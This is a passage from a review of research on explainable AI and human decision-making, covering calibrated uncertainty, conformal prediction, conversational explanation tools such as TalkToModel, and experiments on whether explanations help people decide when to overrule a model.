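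However, that check is weaker than it sounds. In a yes-or-no task, a probability on the correct side of 50% always scores below 0.25, and one on the wrong side scores above it. The result is therefore almost guaranteed by how the score is defined, and it doesn't show that events given a 70% probability happened 70% of the time. The experiment is still good evidence that this display helped a little, but it can't show that calibration was the reason.

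In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in theory why calibrated probabilities should help. They define the value of information as how much it could reduce the expected loss of someone who used it perfectly. For example, suppose that 10% of a doctor's patients have a serious disease, and that missing a case counts as a loss of 20 and an unnecessary referral as a loss of 1. Without further information, the best policy is to refer everyone, which gives an average loss of 0.9 per patient.

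Suppose a calibrated model assigns a 2% risk to 80% of the patients and a 42% risk to the other 20%. If the doctor refers only the second group, the average loss per patient falls to 0.8 × 0.02 × 20 + 0.2 × 0.58 × 1, or about 0.44. Seeing the probabilities therefore reduces the loss by about 0.46 per patient. A model that displayed only the more likely diagnosis would label everyone healthy, so it would not reduce the loss at all.

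In two older experiments that McGrath and colleagues cite, people who had to act on weather forecasts did better when they saw the uncertainty. Players of a farming game earned more, and people deciding when to salt roads made larger profits with error bars, although adding exact probabilities brought no further gain. The rent task offered much less scope for this kind of benefit, because guessing too high and guessing too low were equally bad. Participants could use the uncertainty mainly to decide how much weight to give their own estimates.

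Hullman and colleagues contrast calibrated probabilities with conformal prediction, a popular method that produces a set of possible answers. The method scores how poorly the true answers in past cases fitted the model's output, then finds a cut-off that includes, say, 95% of those scores. For a new case, it lists every answer whose score falls within the cut-off. If the new cases resemble the old ones, the list will contain the true answer at least 95% of the time on average, though possibly less often for some kinds of patients. Because the list does not show which answers are more likely, a doctor whose list contains both "healthy" and "diseased" cannot calculate whether a referral is worthwhile, and the theory provides no single best way to use the list.

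Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can mislead someone who has information the model lacks. If the doctor has noticed a symptom that is missing from the patient's record, the 42% figure may be far too low for this patient, even though it is right on average for patients with similar records. If the doctor has no such information, the model alone would usually make better decisions, and a display can help only by getting the doctor to follow it. The rent experiment was close to this second situation because participants saw essentially the same details the model used, since an apartment's relative size follows from its floor area and number of bedrooms.

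### Uncertainty in language models

A language model can express doubt in words, and software can highlight the least certain parts of an answer. The effects again depend on presentation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, cites experiments in which uncertain wording changed how much people relied on an answer. It also cites experiments in which citations could increase trust even when they gave the answer weak support. Records of real conversations are less informative on this point because they show what users typed next but seldom what they believed or decided.

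*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on how finely to break down the uncertainty shown to users. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens, the words or word fragments a model produces, made people agree with the AI more often. The paper suggests that such detailed cues can increase acceptance without helping people detect errors. Showing one uncertainty level for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

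An intermediate version, which the paper calls "relation-level", also lowered people's confidence, but it made them check less. They clicked on fewer links, ran fewer web searches and reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information, although they did not agree with it more often. Measuring only agreement would have missed this change. People seem to have relied on the display instead of checking the answer themselves, which is risky if the model is confidently wrong.

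## Do practitioners want to question a model in conversation, and does it help them?

With a fixed explanation, such as a rent curve or a list of bail rules, people can get answers only to the questions its designer anticipated. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 26 people who already used explanations at work, and 25 of them wanted to question models in conversation. The group then built a conversational system that helped people find facts about a model more quickly and accurately. Much less evidence shows that conversation helps people decide when to overrule a model, and one experiment suggests that it can make them worse at this.

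### What the practitioners wanted

Each interview lasted 30 minutes. Fourteen participants were doctors and researchers who studied models that diagnose diseases. The other 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used methods like LIME and SHAP, and 16 had more than a year's experience with such tools.

The practitioners looked at the five to eight highest-scoring features for each prediction that interested them. Twenty-one also checked whether certain features pushed the prediction up or down. Only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood how any other method worked, so most were reading scores without knowing how the software had calculated them.

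| Complaint about current explanations | Participants (of 26) |
|---|---|
| No way to hold a conversation | 25 |
| No way to follow up on an explanation | 24 |
| No indication of how accurate the explanation is | 24 |
| No way to ask custom questions | 23 |
| Few explanations for subgroups, such as older patients | 21 |

One participant worried constantly about using a wrong explanation or ignoring a right one. Many imagined treating the model as a colleague they could ask to justify a diagnosis. Twenty-four participants wanted to stop writing commands to generate explanations, and 17 wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them.

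The paper gives the number who wanted dialogue as 24 in one place and 25 in another. The figures probably differ because 24 people raised the idea themselves, and one of the other two agreed when the interviewers asked them both about it.

It is hard to know what produced such striking agreement. In describing their method, the researchers do not explain how they found participants or turned spoken answers into counts. One participant mentioned MUSE, the method behind the bail explanations, so some participants may have known Lakkaraju's work. Everyone interviewed was already using explanation tools, so the study missed people who had tried them and given up. A researcher who studies a model for months probably has more follow-up questions than a doctor who glances at a risk score between patients.

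Practitioners may want to question a model in conversation, but that doesn't mean it would lead to better decisions, just as higher trust ratings didn't mean better decisions in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

### A design for explanatory conversations

Lakkaraju and colleagues drew five design principles from the interviews. A system should work out which explanation a request calls for, give an informative answer, attach a reliable measure of confidence, require no coding, and use the earlier conversation as context. They proposed building such a system from four parts: a language module that interprets the request, a module that runs the explanation, a module that writes the answer, and a graphical interface.

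The researchers illustrated the idea with an imagined conversation about lung cancer. A user asks why a model rated a group of women over 65 as high-risk. The system answers that most of them smoked and that living in a large city also contributed. It says the user can be confident in these reasons because the explanations have high fidelity, although the bail study had shown that high-fidelity explanations can mislead.

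When the user expresses surprise about the city, the system changes that feature and reports that doing so can flip the prediction for 4 of the 15 women. This is better evidence, and it is close to the causal explanations that Lakkaraju and Bastani had suggested.

### How TalkToModel answers a question

The group's working system, TalkToModel, answers users' questions about models that classify rows in a table, such as patient records. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it on a model that predicts diabetes. In the paper's sample conversation, a user asks how important body mass index (BMI) is to the predictions for people over thirty.

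1. A language model called T5 translates the question into commands. Here, they select the patients over 30 and find where BMI ranks among the features. The software prevents T5 from producing anything that is not a valid command. If the user then asks about "these people", another command retrieves the earlier selection.
2. The system calculates feature attributions in five ways, using SHAP and four settings of LIME, and selects the most faithful one by the test described below.
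3. The system inserts the result into a prewritten template. The answer is that BMI ranks 2.86 on average among eight features, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.69 to 3.04, and is "highly important". Slack and colleagues used templates so that a language model could not invent findings.

The test in the second step checks whether the features an attribution ranks highest really affect the prediction. If *f*(*x*) is the predicted probability for patient *x*, each attribution's score is

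faithfulness = Σ (*k* = 1 to *K*) average of | *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with random changes to the top *k* features) |

With eight features, *K* is 4, and the system averages over 10,000 small random changes. If two scores are very close, it uses the attribution that is more stable when the input changes slightly.

Unlike fidelity, this score depends on what happens when the inputs change. An attribution that credited only features the model ignored would score zero. However, the score is used only to rank the five attributions, and it does not appear in the answer about BMI. The confidence interval in that answer is for BMI's average rank, not the accuracy of the explanation, so it does not provide what 24 of the 26 interviewees had asked for.

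Another risk is that the system can mistranslate a user's question into commands. On 190 test questions about the diabetes data, T5 produced exactly the right commands 76.8% of the time, and 51.2% of the time when the question needed a combination of commands absent from its training data. A clear answer may therefore address a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

### Finding facts about a model

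Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular open-source dashboard, which presents charts and controls on separate tabs. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with little or no knowledge of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model with each tool, in random order, and could choose "could not determine".

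| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: accuracy on those answers | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group: accuracy on those answers | 62.5% | 100% |

The healthcare workers answered about 79% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, if unanswered questions count as wrong. Across all participants, the median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard. 73% of the healthcare workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the machine learning group. One person in the machine learning group preferred to look at the data and draw conclusions without help.

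Much of the gap arose because people had trouble finding things on the dashboard. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with it were on two questions about the most important features for an individual prediction. To answer these, they had to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features.

A small study with the same dashboard software suggests what mistakes people make. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) asked participants which feature mattered most to a heart disease prediction for one patient. When using the dashboard, all five participants instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients. With the chat version, four of the five gave the right feature for that patient. But when asked to describe the model that made the predictions, one person described the language model running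 the chat. The researchers excluded five of ten recruits for not completing the study properly, so these results are only illustrative.

A newer language model can make such conversations work better. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimXAI*, kept TalkToModel's explanation methods but replaced its parser and templates with a single language model that calls the methods directly. In a test with 30 people, users completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns than with TalkToModel. But the language model also words the answers, so they can include claims that the methods' output doesn't support, which templates were meant to prevent. On two small test sets, the output fully supported 93.6% and 91.5% of the answers.

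In all these tests, participants mainly answered factual questions about a model. A typical TalkToModel question was whether glucose mattered more than age to the prediction for patient 49. No participant had to decide whether to accept the diagnosis.

### Deciding whether to follow the model

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) did test such decisions in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*. They asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. One group saw only the prediction, while the others could also explore explanations through one of four interfaces. The basic chat used buttons and menus. The "evaluative" chat also steered people towards the three features they had said mattered most to their first answer.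 In the last version, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, answered typed questions.

Two of the measures cover cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. "Rightly switched" is the share of the AI's correct answers that the person adopted. "Rightly kept" is the share of the person's own correct answers that they kept.

| Explanations | Agreement with the AI | Rightly switched | Rightly kept | Correct decisions | Average minutes |
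|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 34 |
| Basic chat | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 52 |
| Evaluative chat | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 62 |

Every interface made people agree with the AI more and made them more likely to abandon a correct answer. These losses offset most of the gains from accepting good advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059), and no group matched the 70% it would have scored by always following the AI.

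The effect of conversation itself is less clear. People with GPT-4 kept correct answers significantly less often than people with the dashboard, but people with the basic chat did not. He and colleagues suggest that fluent answers gave people an illusion of understanding the system. Fatigue could also have contributed, since the GPT-4 group took nearly twice as long as the dashboard group. The AI was wrong only three times, so each person's "rightly kept" figure rests on at most three cases. The GPT-4 group was also a follow-up outside the preregistered plan, so this comparison needs repeating.

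The paper's abstract reports that conversation can lead to better understanding than a dashboard, but the hypothesis test did not support this. One objective measure was how closely the features people named as important matched the SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this measure than the other groups with explanations. The abstract also reports higher trust, but people with explanations scored higher than people without them on only one of three trust scales, with no significant difference between the dashboard and the chats.

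One apparent replication should not count as independent evidence. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 57 people who checked security alerts for drones. Its reliance measures have the same means, standard deviations and test statistics as those of He and colleagues, to the last digit, which would be very unlikely with different people doing a different task.

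### Can conversation teach people to read explanations?

A good human explainer can improve people's understanding. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), Zhang, Yang and Li had 120 people study explanations of image classifiers. Half then chatted with a human expert they believed was an AI system, while the others reread the material for 15 minutes. Before and after, everyone tried to pick the most accurate of three models. The models had given each image the same label, so participants could compare them only by their explanations, which marked the parts of each image that had influenced the model.

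Among people who saw LIME explanations, talking to an expert raised the share of correct choices from 38%, barely above chance, to 53%. Among those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, the share rose from 82% to 92%. Rereading made little difference with either method. People who talked to an expert also came to trust the explanation methods more, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

Zhang and colleagues chose images for which the better model had the more sensible explanation. The experiment therefore measured how well people learned to read reliable explanations. The extra trust could be harmful if an explanation were misleading. Many of the participants' questions were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is or what the colours mean. A short written guide might answer some of these just as well.

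Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested that possibility with 42 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. Everyone saw charts of how a deliberately flawed model used each feature. During practice, participants could consult either a language-model assistant or a set of written questions and answers. They then made new predictions without either aid.

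Both groups beat the model: the chat group's average error was 101 rentals and the other group's was 98, compared with about 121 for the model. The groups also did about equally well on questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this. But their figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in average error from about 10 rentals in favour of chat to about 15 against it, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Participants made only modest use of the help they were offered, and the study had no group without it.

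### Making it easier to say no

Language models can also write a single explanation with no conversation, with mixed results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which such explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. Average accuracy did not improve, and fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanation was persuasive.

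On LSAT questions, however, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a clear benefit. People who read a language model's explanations accepted 89.2% of its correct answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong. They scored 72.5% overall, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the predictions and 60% for the model alone. These percentages are consistent with as few as 200 decisions per group, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

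One possible reason is that a reader can check an argument about a logic puzzle against the puzzle, whereas a loan officer can't check whether an applicant will repay. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research suggesting that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. But the type of task can't be the only reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and their explanations lowered accuracy when the model was wrong. In the newer study, explanations by experts brought people to only 55.5%, so something about the language model's explanations may have made its errors easier to spot.

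Designers have also tried "cognitive forcing", which means adding steps that make people think before they accept advice. Research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* suggests that this can reduce over-reliance but takes more effort. Even when He and colleagues asked everyone for an answer before showing them the AI's, many people gave up correct answers. Their evaluative chat, which prompted people to revisit their own reasons, did not solve the problem either.

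Other measures give people a reason to doubt an answer or a way to check it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments in which links to sources helped people reject wrong answers, and questions that prompted them to reason helped them spot flawed claims. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also recommends disclaimers and extra clicks at critical points. But a measure that merely makes people rely on the AI less may lead them to reject good advice.

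The wording of an assistant's challenge matters too. In the experiments in *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people took longer and were more frustrated when the assistant raised alternatives and questions without giving grounds for them, with no significant gain in accuracy. Concise challenges that gave grounds worked much better. A loan officer might therefore get more help from a note that the applicant has repaid two similar loans than from the prompt "Are you sure?"
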